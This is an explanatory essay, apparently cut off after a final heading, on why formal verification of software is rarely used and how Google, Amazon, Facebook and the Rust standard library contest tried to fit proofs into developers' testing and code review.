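# Do the lessons of getting developers to use formal verification hold for code written by AI agents?

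## What is formal verification, and why do few developers use it?

Formal verification uses machine-checked reasoning to prove that a program satisfies a stated property for every input the statement covers. It belongs to a group of techniques called formal methods, in which engineers use mathematical models to develop systems. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and some cryptographic software, and a few large companies verify parts of their own code. Most programmers rely on testing instead. They run the program on some inputs, compare the results with what they expected, and trust that it also works correctly on the inputs they did not try.

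The difference shows up even in a toy program. Reid, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Towards making formal methods normal*, used a few lines of Rust, a language popular for systems software. The code multiplies two whole numbers, a and b, each between 1 and 1000, and asserts that the result lies between 1 and 1,000,000. (An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error if its condition is false.)

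A unit test runs the code on values that the programmer picked. If the programmer picks 8 and 7 and the code returns 56, the test passes, but it has checked only one pair of numbers out of a million.

A property-based test states a general rule, and a library chooses the values to test it on. Reid and colleagues wrote theirs for proptest, a Rust library that draws random values of a and b from the permitted range, runs the code on them and reports any failure. A thousand runs test at most a thousand pairs and support a reasonable guess about the rest.

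A proof covers all million pairs. It establishes this statement:

for all a and b, if 1 ≤ a ≤ 1000 and 1 ≤ b ≤ 1000, then 1 ≤ a × b ≤ 1,000,000.

Reid and colleagues kept the text of the property-based test but changed how the software interprets the range, from "pick random numbers from here" to "for every number in here".

With numbers this small, a laptop could try every pair. But code that accepts any two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Random testing can also miss the inputs that matter. The post that announced Kani (2022), a verification tool for Rust, gives the example of a function that stretches a rectangle by a whole-number factor. The rule under test was that the stretched rectangle can always hold the original. The function passed a unit test and tests on thousands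 of random rectangles. Kani found in less than a second that a factor of 0 breaks the rule. A factor of 1 breaks it too. A random generator that draws from all 64-bit numbers will almost never produce either one.

The same thing can happen in production code. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Amazon's implementation of QUIC, a network protocol. A fuzzer, which runs software on generated inputs, missed the fault in 16.8 million runs, while the Kani verifier found it in 20 seconds. The gap was smaller for another bug in the same code, which Kani found in 2.8 seconds and the fuzzer in under a minute.

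### What goes into a proof

A specification states precisely what the code must do, and a proof shows only that the code meets that specification. A contract is the specification of a single function, with a precondition that must hold before the function runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. In the multiplication example, the precondition is the pair of ranges and the postcondition is the bound on the result. Without the precondition, the property is false, because 0 times anything is 0 and the product of two large 32-bit numbers does not fit in 32 bits.

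A specification can be true of the code and still catch few mistakes. The bound from 1 to 1,000,000 holds for multiplication, but it would also hold if the programmer had typed a plus sign by mistake, since the sum of a and b lies between 2 and 2,000. It would even hold for a function that always returns 7. A specification is vacuous if a tool can prove it but it rules out little or no wrong behaviour, and this one is close to vacuous. Delmas and colleagues warn of a worse case, where a careless assumption can exclude every possible input. Any property then passes, because there is nothing left to check.

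The verifier is the program that checks whether code meets its specification. CBMC, a verifier for C programs that Kani also uses, looks for an input that makes the code fail. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works. CBMC turns the program and its assertions into one large logical formula, which has a solution only if some input makes an assertion fail. For the multiplication, the formula amounts to "a and b are between 1 and 1000, r is their 32-bit product, and r is below 1 or above 1,000,000". A general-purpose solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, the programmer gets a concrete failing case. If it establishes that there are none, it has proved that the assertions hold. The solver may also run out of time or memory, which leaves the question unanswered.

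CBMC and Kani start from a proof harness, a short, test-like function that the programmer writes to call the code with unconstrained inputs, so that the verifier can check all of them. At Amazon, where Chong and colleagues developed their method, harnesses follow a fixed pattern. They create the data without giving it particular values, assume the preconditions, call the function and assert the postconditions. A harness for the multiplication would take about five lines.

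Every proof relies on a trusted base of things it doesn't prove: the verifier, the compiler, the runtime, the model of the hardware and the stated assumptions. The multiplication proof is good only if the verifier has no relevant bug, the compiler produces the right machine code, the processor multiplies correctly, and nobody calls the function with 5,000. Engineers can shrink the trusted base with extra work. One example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with a famous proof. According to its developers' *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel on some processor types, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the boot code, the handwritten assembly and the handling of caches, which people have reviewed by hand.

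### Three families of tools

Verification tools differ most in how much work they leave to a person. Model checkers such as CBMC and Kani leave the least. The person writes the harness, constrains the inputs and sets a limit on how many times the tool should unroll each loop. On Hifitime, a time-keeping library for aerospace work, Delmas and colleagues report 1,674 lines of harness code for about 9,500 lines of implementation. (They put the proportion at 22%, although those line counts give nearer 18%.)

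Loops are hard to verify automatically. Delmas and colleagues tried Kani on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which needs at most 93 iterations for 64-bit numbers, and the check had not finished after an hour. When they added a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every iteration, the check took about half a second, but it proved only that the result is positive. The solver could not prove the more useful postcondition that the result divides both inputs.

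Programmers routinely write such conditions when they use annotation-based verifiers. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus does a similar job for Rust. The programmer writes contracts and loop invariants alongside the code, a solver attempts the proof, and the programmer adds hints if it fails. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experienced Dafny users, one of whom described a function that takes a percentage off a price. The contract required a price of at least zero and a percentage from 0 to 100, and its postcondition was a result of at least zero. The code was correct, but Dafny could not prove it without an extra line about multiplication as a hint, because solvers struggle when a program multiplies two unknown numbers. The contract was also incomplete, since it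 allowed a discounted price higher than the original.

These annotations can be several times as long as the code itself. The research paper *Verus* (2024) reports 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of implementation across several systems. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same tool for an operating system kernel and had a somewhat lower ratio, with 20,100 lines of specification and proof for 6,000 lines of executable code. The verified part took one and a half person-years.

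Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq require the most human effort. A person writes the proof in steps, with some automatic help, and the system checks each one. For the multiplication, the steps would be that two numbers of at least 1 have a product of at least 1, that two numbers of at most 1000 have a product of at most 1,000,000, and that 1,000,000 fits in 32 bits. In return, the trusted base can be very small. In Rocq, a compact program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so a bug in the much larger code that helped build it cannot let a false proof through. This check covers only the proof, and anyone who runs a compiled Lean program must also trust Lean's compiler, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out.

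The standard example of how much work formal verification takes is the seL4 kernel, whose developers used a proof assistant named Isabelle. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the figures as of 2009: 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Chen and colleagues divide the 20 person-years into 11 for the kernel and 9 for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Their own kernel took a little over 3 lines of proof per line of code. The tools account for only part of that improvement, since the two kernels differ and Chen and colleagues had sixteen more years of other people's experience to draw on.

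### Where the code comes from

Developers who share a code base usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that others can examine before anyone merges it. In code review, another developer reads the proposal and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Continuous integration (CI) runs automatic checks, mostly tests, on every proposal.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. Given a task, it takes the human author's place, editing the files, running the tests, fixing what fails and opening the pull request. Where a person still has to approve the result, agents can easily produce more code than reviewers have the time and concentration to judge. The best-known advice on getting developers to verify their code came from teams at Google, Amazon and Facebook between about 2018 and 2021, who assumed that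 the author was human.

### Why use stayed rare

In 2020 Reid and colleagues estimated informally, without a survey, that "significantly less than 1%" of developers used formal verification. Later accounts give no percentage but also describe its use as rare. Mugnier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiers like Dafny "remain sparsely used", and Kleppmann called formal methods uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft.

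Economics explains a good deal of why few developers use formal verification. *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, argues that methods for getting software right compete on how much correctness they provide for the money. Formal methods could come closest to perfection, but testing, code review and safer languages were better value for most programmers. One early success, the software for line 14 of the Paris metro, took six years and 115,000 lines in a specialised notation. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper, but says that before AI, the bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proofs.

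Part of the expense is writing the specification. Most software has never had a thorough one. Reid and colleagues think this is because teams get little in return for writing one and updating it whenever the software changes. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed 29 interviews with people who use annotation-based verifiers or proof assistants. In some projects, the specification caused more delay than the proof. People knew roughly what they wanted from the code but could not state it precisely. Eleven interviewees said either that verification is feasible only where requirements are well defined or that it is of little use where they are not. A lot of commercial software does not have well-defined requirements.

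Nineteen of the 29 also said that the expertise required holds back adoption, and 12 mentioned the steep learning curve. These were mostly academics, and more than half of the full group had helped to build the tools they used, so they had reason to judge them favourably. The sample also leaves out people who tried verification and gave up. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) surveyed 31 users of languages like Dafny, and 64.5% had struggled to design a proof that the tool would accept. Beginners and experienced users did not differ significantly on this, though a sample of 31 could easily miss a real difference. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes work for a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to make the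 tools usable without intensive training. The paper cites studies in which formal methods ended up lowering the cost of development, though a team has to learn to use them first.

Code also keeps changing while developers learn to verify it. Twelve of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the work of keeping proofs up to date, and eight complained of unstable proofs, which can break after a slight change to a definition. The advice from the interviews was to verify code that has stopped changing. Most developers' job is to change code, so a proof may need repair long before it has benefited them. Reid and colleagues wanted the benefits of verification to outweigh the effort every week, but they admitted in a footnote that much of it would fail that test over a month, or even a year.

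## What does it mean for verification to pay for itself every week?

Researchers who want to spread formal verification usually take a method that gives strong guarantees and try to make it easier to learn. Reid and colleagues instead wanted to add a little more assurance to what ordinary developers already do. They suggested that the number of developers using formal methods could grow a hundredfold within a decade, but they didn't expect to achieve this by telling teams that correctness matters more than the teams realise.

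The argument starts with testing because developers already do a lot of it. To write a test, a developer picks a piece of code to check, sets up the data it needs and states something that should be true of the result. A verifier needs all three. If it can reuse the test, the developer does this work only once, and any effort put into the tests also helps the proofs.

The developer does have to do some extra work, because an ordinary unit test covers a single case. In *How can we formally verify Rust for Linux?*, Reid later suggested writing a test with fixed values and then replacing those values with parameters. Running the test with random values for the parameters is fuzzing, and running it with symbols that stand for any value is verification. Reid and colleagues admitted that this takes practice, but they thought fuzzing was already pushing developers towards more general tests.

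They also saw testing as a check on the proofs. A proof can easily start from a wrong assumption about the network, the hardware or the operating system. Tests usually reveal the mistake because they run on the real system.

### Why a week?

Cheap verification still has to give something back, and soon. The rule that Reid and colleagues proposed is that in each week of using a tool, the benefit should cover the additional cost. They put it in words, but it is easy to write down. Let c(t) be the hours that the tool costs a developer in week t, and b(t) the hours that it saves. The weekly test is

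b(t) − c(t) ≥ 0 in every week t.

The more familiar test looks only at the total:

the sum of b(t) − c(t) over all weeks > 0.

A tool that passes the weekly test never loses time overall, but a tool can fail it and still save a lot of time overall.

Suppose a developer spends 5 hours a week for ten weeks on proofs about one module. The proofs save no time until they are finished, and then they save 80 hours of debugging. The project takes 50 hours and saves 80, so it passes the total test with a net saving of 30 hours, but it fails the weekly test in each of the ten weeks. If the proofs had saved 8 hours a week from the start, the developer would have been 3 hours ahead every week, and the project would have passed both tests with the same net saving.

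The timing matters because a developer in week three doesn't know that the 80 hours are coming. If the proofs never go through, the 50 hours are lost, so the project is worth starting, on average, only if the chance of success is above 62.5% (50 divided by 80). The developers Reid and colleagues interviewed were sceptical and seemed to think the odds were against them. Reid and colleagues doubted that advocacy would change this, but thought a good first experience might, as long as developers could have it within the time they were willing to risk. This is why they chose a week, though they call it a hypothesis and offer no data that would favour a week over a day or a month.

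Their reason supports a slightly looser rule. A developer who saved 20 hours in the first week will probably accept losing 2 in a later week. The problem is a long stretch of losses before the first gain, so the running total may matter more than any single week. In the invented example, the running total falls to 50 hours below zero before verification saves any time.

The developer also has to notice the benefit. Reid and colleagues stress that people change their habits only if they feel that the reward exceeds the effort. This is particularly difficult with proofs, because a successful proof mostly confirms what the developer already believed, while a tool that finds a bug gives the developer something to fix. *Research risks in the Rust verification project* (2021), the team's list of what could go wrong, includes a preconception its members had met, that verification "tells you what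 you already knew". Managers also need convincing, and Reid and colleagues pointed out that many formal methods fit poorly with the measures managers already use, such as the share of the code that the tests run.

### One test, two uses

The team prototyped the idea with a library, propverify, that copied proptest's interface so that one test could serve for both random testing and proof.

*Using the `propverify` library to verify Rust programs* (2020), the team's tutorial, includes a deliberate mistake in a test that multiplies two numbers from 1 to 1000. The test asserts that the product is less than 1,000,000, when it should allow 1,000,000 itself. Of the million possible pairs, only 1000 and 1000 exposes the mistake. Random testing reported a pass, as it nearly always would, because a thousand uniform draws have about a one in a thousand chance of including that pair.

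The developer then uses a different command on the same file to run the test with KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. KLEE runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, follows each path the code can take, and uses a solver to find values that lead down that path. Here it found a path where the test passes, with both numbers equal to 1, and a path where it fails, with both equal to 1000, which makes the mistake obvious.

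The tutorial acknowledges that its example favours the verifier. In other cases random testing finds a bug quickly while the verifier runs for hours or days. One reason is the number of paths, which is about a billion in a program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches. So the team wanted developers to switch between the two, for example using random testing for quick feedback on new code and a verifier before sending it for review. Amazon's proof harnesses looked similar but ran only under one verifier, CBMC. The team's prototype library worked with KLEE and with Crux, a verifier that can check all paths at once. *Rust testing or verifying* (2020), which announced the library, called it a very early research prototype and said that the team had not looked seriously at how well the approach scaled.

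Other people have since made the idea work in production. Kani's *From Fuzzing to Proof* (2022) describes how Bolero, a testing framework for Rust, can run one harness under several fuzzers or under the Kani verifier. In its example, both methods found an off-by-one error in a function that counts back from the end of a list. The harness used only lists of five numbers. After the fix, the fuzzer tried more than a million inputs without a failure, and Kani proved in under a second that no list of that length could cause one. The post still recommends fuzzing, because a fuzzer runs the real program on a real machine.

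Amazon's QUIC code uses this arrangement. According to Delmas and colleagues, one extra line turns an existing fuzz test into a Kani proof. That is about as little work as a proof could require of a developer, at least in a project that already has good fuzz tests. Delmas and colleagues caution that the projects they studied had chosen to adopt Kani, so these may be favourable cases.

### What the Google team gave up

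Reid and colleagues acknowledged that this approach meant giving up on proving software 100% correct and on detailed specifications. They aimed instead to make software more trustworthy, and noted that even software with a machine-checked proof of full correctness can contain bugs.

Along with the specifications, Reid and colleagues risked losing the benefit of writing them. People who use formal methods often say that writing a specification improves the design because it forces them to think early about what the system should do. Reid and colleagues called this "Useful Awkwardness", a term from research on programming language design. The extra steps are a nuisance, but people learn from them and may lose that learning if a tool removes the steps. Reid and colleagues hoped the loss would be small, since fans of writing tests before code claim much the same benefit for that method.

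There is little evidence on how large the loss is. Five of the 29 interviewees in the study by Brugger and colleagues said verification had helped them understand their code better, and one said this can lead to faster code. Others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it, because the researchers asked about verification in general.

Reusing tests saves effort, but it also carries over their mistakes. In the time-keeping library Hifitime, one function had a sign error that gave wrong answers for negative durations of more than a century. An existing test expected the wrong answer because its author had based it on what the code returned. Verifying the function against that test would have confirmed the bug. Delmas and colleagues found the error by writing a contract, with the help of an AI coding assistant, from the documented rule for how the library stores durations.

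### What could go wrong in the first week

Much of the paper by Reid and colleagues is about what stops developers before they see any benefit. Many have trouble getting the tool to run at all. Verifiers often need the program, and sometimes libraries that other people wrote, to be prepared in a special way. *Rust testing or verifying* describes the team's own tools as having a "horrifically complicated set of dependencies".

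After installing the tool, a developer has to choose a goal, which is hard without knowing what the tool can do. The next step is choosing settings, and KLEE has more than 140 command-line options. That flexibility suits researchers, but newcomers have to guess which options matter. The results can be just as confusing. A developer needs to know where the bug is and how to reproduce it, and *Research risks in the Rust verification project* asks whether users can even tell a failure from a timeout easily.

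Some trouble would remain even with a well-designed tool. Solvers are reliable only for certain kinds of property. For others, one tool may succeed where another never finishes, and a new version may fail on a proof that the old version completed. Reid and colleagues compare this to flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably and are just as unsettling. The unpredictability also makes the weekly rule hard to keep. A developer who gains 3 hours a week from a verifier and then loses an 8-hour day to a stuck proof has lost almost three weeks of gains.

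### How the project ended

The team aimed to get half of the Rust developers at Google to use its tools. It deliberately set the target high because enthusiasts and people who had studied formal methods at university might be enough to reach 10%, but reaching 50% would require tools that suited the median developer. The team planned to run case studies and pilots, measure the benefit, and use the results to justify further investment.

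The tools first had to work on real Rust programs, but initially they could handle only small ones. The team spent most of its first year extending KLEE and writing the missing libraries. It then tried the tools on a Rust version of the standard Unix commands and on Rust code for the Linux kernel, and in both cases unfinished parts of the tools still caused problems. In a talk on the kernel work, Reid said that the approach was "not usable yet" and that the work had neither found a bug nor verified anything. Reid had to write the test in a more primitive form because propverify did not yet work with the way the kernel code was built.

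The team closed the project before running any pilots. In a farewell post on the site of Project Oak, a related Google project, the team blamed timing. The developers who might have used the tools were still busy with the basics of supporting a new language in a large company and felt no strong need for an unproven research idea. The amount of work left for a small team was also a factor. The Project Oak code repository has been read-only since July 2023.

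No group of ordinary developers at Google ever used the tools long enough to compare a week's effort with its benefits. The closure therefore isn't evidence against the rule, because nobody found out whether verification could meet it. The rule counts only the developer's hours and leaves out the year someone else had to spend on the tools before a developer could sensibly try them. Judged by the same weekly standard, the team's own project took more effort than it returned the whole time it ran.

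### The view from sales calls

Mike Dodds, a scientist at the American research company Galois, came to a similar view by trying to sell formal methods. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* (2025) recounts that most sales conversations ended without a project because the two sides couldn't find one that would help the client. He attributes this to each client's break-even line. A project goes ahead if its benefits, which include being able to sleep at night, justify the money, people and training it requires. The seL4 kernel shows what is possible, but it was a research effort, whereas a paying client compares a proof with everything else the same money could buy.

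Dodds (2024) wrote in the slides *Proofs in the Wild* that the successful projects succeeded by proving very restricted properties, choosing very small systems or using huge amounts of labour.

Timing matters to companies too. A theorem-proving project starts with definitions, moves to intermediate results and delivers most of its value when someone proves the main theorem. Clients would ask what they could get for a given time and budget, and sometimes it was just a few definitions. When Dodds suggested four times as long and eight times the money, they mostly didn't call back. Testing is much easier to sell, since a few tests usually find a few bugs. Dodds doesn't set a deadline as short as a week, and a company can presumably wait longer than a single developer, but the advice is much the same. A small first project should bring a small, real benefit, so that the client wants a bigger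 one.

Reid and colleagues at Google thought that developers reject formal verification partly because of how they perceive it, and that they need a better introduction to the tools. Oliveira and colleagues similarly recommend simpler interfaces and better teaching materials. Dodds instead thinks that engineers are mostly rational about costs and benefits, and that many verification projects aren't worth it for them. If Dodds is right, a friendlier tool helps only if it lowers the real costs or raises the real benefits.

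The Google paper concedes in a footnote that a lot of verification would fail even a yearly test. If so, the sceptical developers had a point, which partly supports Dodds. Even among the 29 verification users whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed, ten named cost and benefit as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said the trade-off depends on how critical the software is. However, Dodds's evidence comes from selling specialist projects, so it applies less to a free tool that runs inside an existing test suite.

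Verification is even harder to justify when cheaper methods, such as testing, could find some of the same problems. Dodds describes being asked whether a proof is the best use of a client's money when the client has no test suite. A fair calculation should credit the proof only with what those methods would have missed. In the invented example, suppose that a few more tests would have saved 60 of the 80 hours. The proof then saves only 20 more hours for 50 hours of work, so it takes more time than it saves overall, not just in some weeks. Developers could avoid this problem by verifying only code that has already been checked in every other way, as Galois did with a cryptographic library for Amazon that people had audited for years. Dodds admits that this leaves very few customers.

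The alternative is to make verification take less effort or make it more useful. The Google team worked mainly on reducing the effort. Dodds suspects that the benefit may be easier to improve, because clients often want something other than correctness. The Galois article describes a maker of high-assurance systems that saw no value in making its product more reliable, since it neither won nor lost sales on reliability. But its engineers were writing millions of compliance tests by hand, which slowed releases, and the company could not sell the product without those tests.

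## What happened when companies tried to fit verification into developers' work?

The Google project closed before ordinary developers had used its tools, but Chong and colleagues at Amazon got further and published their numbers. They verified parts of AWS C Common, an open-source library of basic data structures and error handling that other Amazon software, including an encryption toolkit, depends on. They wanted to prove memory safety, meaning that the code never reads or writes outside the memory allocated to it, uses memory after releasing it, or follows an invalid pointer. The proofs also ruled out other faults, such as division by zero.

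One full-time verification engineer and two interns worked on the library for 24 weeks. They verified 171 entry points, the functions where a check starts, and reported 83 issues to the library's developers. Two issues were high severity, 31 medium and 50 low. If all three worked the full 24 weeks, the project took 72 person-weeks. That is about 2.4 entry points and 1.2 issues per person-week, and one high-severity issue per 36 person-weeks.

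Both high-severity issues were integer overflows, in which a number too large for its format wraps round to a smaller one. Chong and colleagues give an example from the library's array list, a list that grows as a program adds items. A list of 2³⁰ items of 64 bytes each needs 2³⁶ bytes. On a 32-bit machine that number doesn't fit, so the multiplication wraps round to 0 and the program sets aside no memory for a list that looks valid. (The paper gives a small size above zero, but 2³⁶ is a multiple of 2³².) The developers had tested the library extensively, but many of these overflows had escaped their tests.

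### Four practices

Chong and colleagues credit four practices, all meant to make proofs resemble work the developers already did. The first was to write specifications in C, the library's language, and put them inside the functions they describe.

For the array list, the central specification is a short function that checks whether a list is valid. Each item must be larger than zero bytes. The number of items times the item size must not overflow or exceed the number of bytes the list has reserved. The list's pointer must lead to usable memory of the reserved size, or may be null if that size is zero. Developers argued at length about the pointer condition. Some thought an empty list could have any pointer, while others insisted on null. Having a single definition of validity helped them settle it.

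These specifications also run as ordinary assertions during testing, so a mistaken one can make a test fail. Running them this way exposed inconsistent tests in another Amazon library that uses C Common. C cannot express every property a specialist might want to prove, but Chong and colleagues accepted this limitation because the developers didn't have to learn a new language.

The second practice was to make every proof harness look like a unit test. One of them checks the function that finds the item at a given position in an array list:

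1. It creates a list without giving the fields particular values, and limits the list's size so that the check will finish.
2. It creates a position, which can be any number, and a place to store the answer.
3. It assumes that the list is valid and that the place for the answer exists.
4. It calls the function.
5. It asserts that the list is still valid. If the function reported success, it also asserts that the list has some memory and is longer than the requested position.

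CBMC then checks these assertions, and the memory safety of every step, for every list and position the assumptions allow. But the harness never asserts that the function found the right item. A faulty version that always returned the first item would pass, because returning the first item of a non-empty list is safe.

The average harness had about 20 lines of code. The fixed pattern seems to have made the work faster. A new team member using it verified 1,500 lines of an operating system in one month, whereas two years earlier an expert had needed two months to verify 700 lines of firmware. The comparison is rough because the programs were different.

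The Amazon team had first tried something closer to the Google approach, replacing the fixed values in existing unit tests with unconstrained ones. This was difficult because the fields of a data structure depend on each other. For example, a list that has reserved 100 bytes can't have a null pointer, but a test with fixed values doesn't need to include that rule. So Amazon's harnesses were structured like unit tests, but someone still had to write each one. Amazon's later QUIC work directly reused existing tests, but these were fuzz tests, which already turn generated data into valid inputs.

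The third practice was to keep the proofs in the same repository as the code and run them in CI. The library's developers reviewed the proofs like any other contribution and saw the results next to their test results. In review, they questioned assumptions and suggested further properties to check. They also confirmed that 13 of the overflows CBMC had reported were intentional. The system took about six minutes on average to start, and the median proof then took 88 seconds. All the proofs could run at the same time, so a developer waited only for the slowest one.

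The fourth practice was to send fixes instead of bug reports. The verification team submitted 24 pull requests, each with a proof that the fix worked. Some fixed several issues. The developers merged all 24, and the median time from report to merged fix was five days. They also agreed that a fix with a proof did not need a regression test, which guards against a bug returning. By the end, the third and fifth most active contributors to the library were on the verification team.

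### Who paid for the proofs

At first the developers asked the verification team to help them specify new features, and later they increasingly wrote specifications on their own. By August 2019 they had added 89 contracts to their functions. Nobody seems to have forced them to, so they presumably thought the contracts were worth the effort. These contracts are therefore some of the best available evidence that verification can satisfy the weekly cost-benefit rule for an ordinary developer.

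But the developers did only a small part of the work. The specialists wrote the harnesses, the helper functions and most of the fixes, and built the CI system that ran the proofs. According to Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development*, a summary of the project, the two groups needed each other because developers on a deadline don't have time to write careful specifications and specialists don't know what each function is supposed to do. Developers supplied that knowledge by writing contracts a few lines long, and benefited from proofs that the specialists' work made possible.

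For the company, 72 person-weeks at 40 hours a week is 2,880 hours, or about 35 hours for each issue. If bugs were the only benefit, the project would break even only if the average issue would otherwise have cost the company the equivalent of at least 35 hours of work. That is a lot, given that 60% of the issues were of low severity. Counting only the 33 issues of medium or high severity, it is 87 hours each. This calculation undervalues the project, because the proofs kept running on every later change and the interns presumably learned something. One serious security flaw in such a widely used library could also cost far more than 2,880 hours of work. Chong and colleagues don't report what the issues would have cost, how many hours the developers spent, or how a similar team fared without proofs, so we can't tell from their study whether the investment paid off.

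Developers at Amazon went on to write proofs themselves. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 developers in three teams had written more than 800 memory-safety proofs across more than 18 projects. CI checked as many as 6,000 proofs a day. Roughly 40 proofs per developer is impressive, but 20 developers is a small group for a company of Amazon's size. Tuttle's summary shows that some developers will keep writing proofs in the right setting, but it gives no hours, so it doesn't show how much effort that takes.

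### Results during code review

The best evidence for the third practice comes from Facebook's use of Infer, a static analyser that looks for faults in code without running it. It analyses code in much the same way as some verifiers, but developers use it to find likely bugs, and a clean report does not prove that the code is correct.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways Facebook used Infer. At first, Infer ran every night on all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then set Infer to run on each proposed change and post its findings as code review comments, and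 developers fixed more than 70% of them. Slides for *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a talk by Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, date this "stark lesson" to 2014.

Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team. They explained that a report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to remember how that code works before they can judge the report. During code review they are already thinking about the code. A report on a new change is also more likely to reach the right person, since whoever introduced an old fault may have left the company.

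The two figures do not come from a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered faults anywhere in the code, including some that had caused no obvious trouble for years, while the review comments covered only faults that the change under review had introduced. New faults may be easier to fix, or may matter more. Still, the same analysis was used in both cases, and the difference between almost nothing and 70% is too large to dismiss.

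Sadowski and colleagues, who described Google's static analysis tools in 2018, also saw benefits in reporting problems during review, as Distefano and colleagues note. Chong and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the view that adoption depends on how well a tool fits developers' workflow.

Speed matters a lot when verification is part of developers' work. Infer was meant to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, because a comment that arrives after an hour may come too late for the discussion. In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) argued for analysing code as it changes, so formal reasoning could reach more programs and programmers. He considered it an open scientific challenge to do this with heavier techniques, including CBMC's kind of model checking. Amazon's 88-second proofs suggest that this is feasible, at least for small functions and modest properties.

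On one project, Facebook also had to give up proof to keep pace with its developers. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one of them changes it. One group had spent ten months on a tool to prove that programs contain no data races, and planned to launch it in another year. Then engineers converting part of the Android app to run several tasks at once said they needed help much sooner. The group instead built a faster tool that reported likely races, which met the engineers' needs but was no longer formal verification.

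### The Rust standard library contest

In its next large experiment, Amazon tried to spread the work of verification over many more people. In November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Rust programming language, opened a contest to verify the language's standard library. Rust's compiler normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can bypass some of its checks in code they mark as unsafe. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library has about 34,000 functions, of which roughly 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 use unsafe code internally. The contest's main goal was to prove the absence of undefined behaviour, meaning operations after which the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program will do.

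The organisers divided the work into challenges, each with a target, success criteria and usually a cash reward. Le Blanc and Lam, who solved one of the challenges, list rewards from $5,000 to $25,000 in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025). When they wrote, entrants had completed 9 of the 27 challenges. Of the 9,078 functions in the core part of the library that were unsafe or wrapped unsafe code, only 361 (about 4%) had a contract for Kani, the most widely used tool in the contest.

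The contest brought in outsiders to write proofs, but Amazon's staff did almost all of the reviewing. One employee had reviewed 231 pull requests. A person still had to judge whether the contract specified enough, because CI could confirm only that a proof passed.

Over fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with contracts, and more than 50 proofs with another tool, VeriFast. At that rate, covering the whole library with harnesses would take almost 60 years. Progress was also slowing, and the number of handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025. Cook and colleagues conclude that manual work alone could never cover the library. They also admit they underestimated the time needed for work other than the proofs, such as winning the support of the language's maintainers. The legal agreements with outside institutions took months.

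Amazon responded with Autoharness, a tool that writes simple harnesses automatically. It creates a harness for each library function whose inputs it can generate, and the harness calls the function with every possible input. Kani then checks for several kinds of undefined behaviour, such as out-of-bounds memory access. If the function has a contract, Kani also checks the postcondition, assuming the precondition holds.

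| Result, March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Functions in the library | 33,955 |
| Functions that Autoharness skipped | 17,207 |
| Harnesses that Autoharness generated | 16,748 |
| Generated harnesses that Kani verified | 11,970 |
| Of these, checked against a contract | 295 |
| Handwritten harnesses with a contract | 694 |

Most of the proofs added in the jump from 725 to 11,970 establish much less than the handwritten ones. Cook and colleagues show the harness for a function that shifts the bits of a number to the left. The harness calls the function with an arbitrary number and shift distance, then discards the result. The proof therefore guarantees that the call cannot cause the kinds of undefined behaviour that Kani checks for, but not that the function returns the right result.

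Automatic and manual proofs together check only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, against a contract. The weaker guarantee is still useful for most of the functions that passed without a contract. Of these, 10,194 are not unsafe themselves, and Kani also follows their calls into any unsafe code. The results are hardest to interpret for the other 622, which are unsafe. Such a function may be harmless in every situation, or it may be dangerous in a way that Kani can't detect. Cook and colleagues say that it takes a person or another tool to tell which.

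A failed harness is also ambiguous, because the function may have failed on an input that no correct program would supply. For example, Rust's type for lengths of time stores nanoseconds in a field that should always be below one billion, but Autoharness also tries larger values unless someone states that rule. Automation mainly removed the work of writing the harness. Someone still had to say what the function should do and which inputs it should accept.

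By contrast, VeriFast's proof of the library's linked list directly covers 19 functions and works for lists of any length. A linked list stores items separately and connects them with pointers, which makes mistakes easy. For the function that adds an item at the front, the contract requires the resulting list to contain the new item followed by all the old ones. The author had to make small changes to the code for the proof, then used a tool to check that they did not alter its behaviour. CI runs the proof and this check, and also confirms that the original code still matches the official library.

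### No new vulnerabilities

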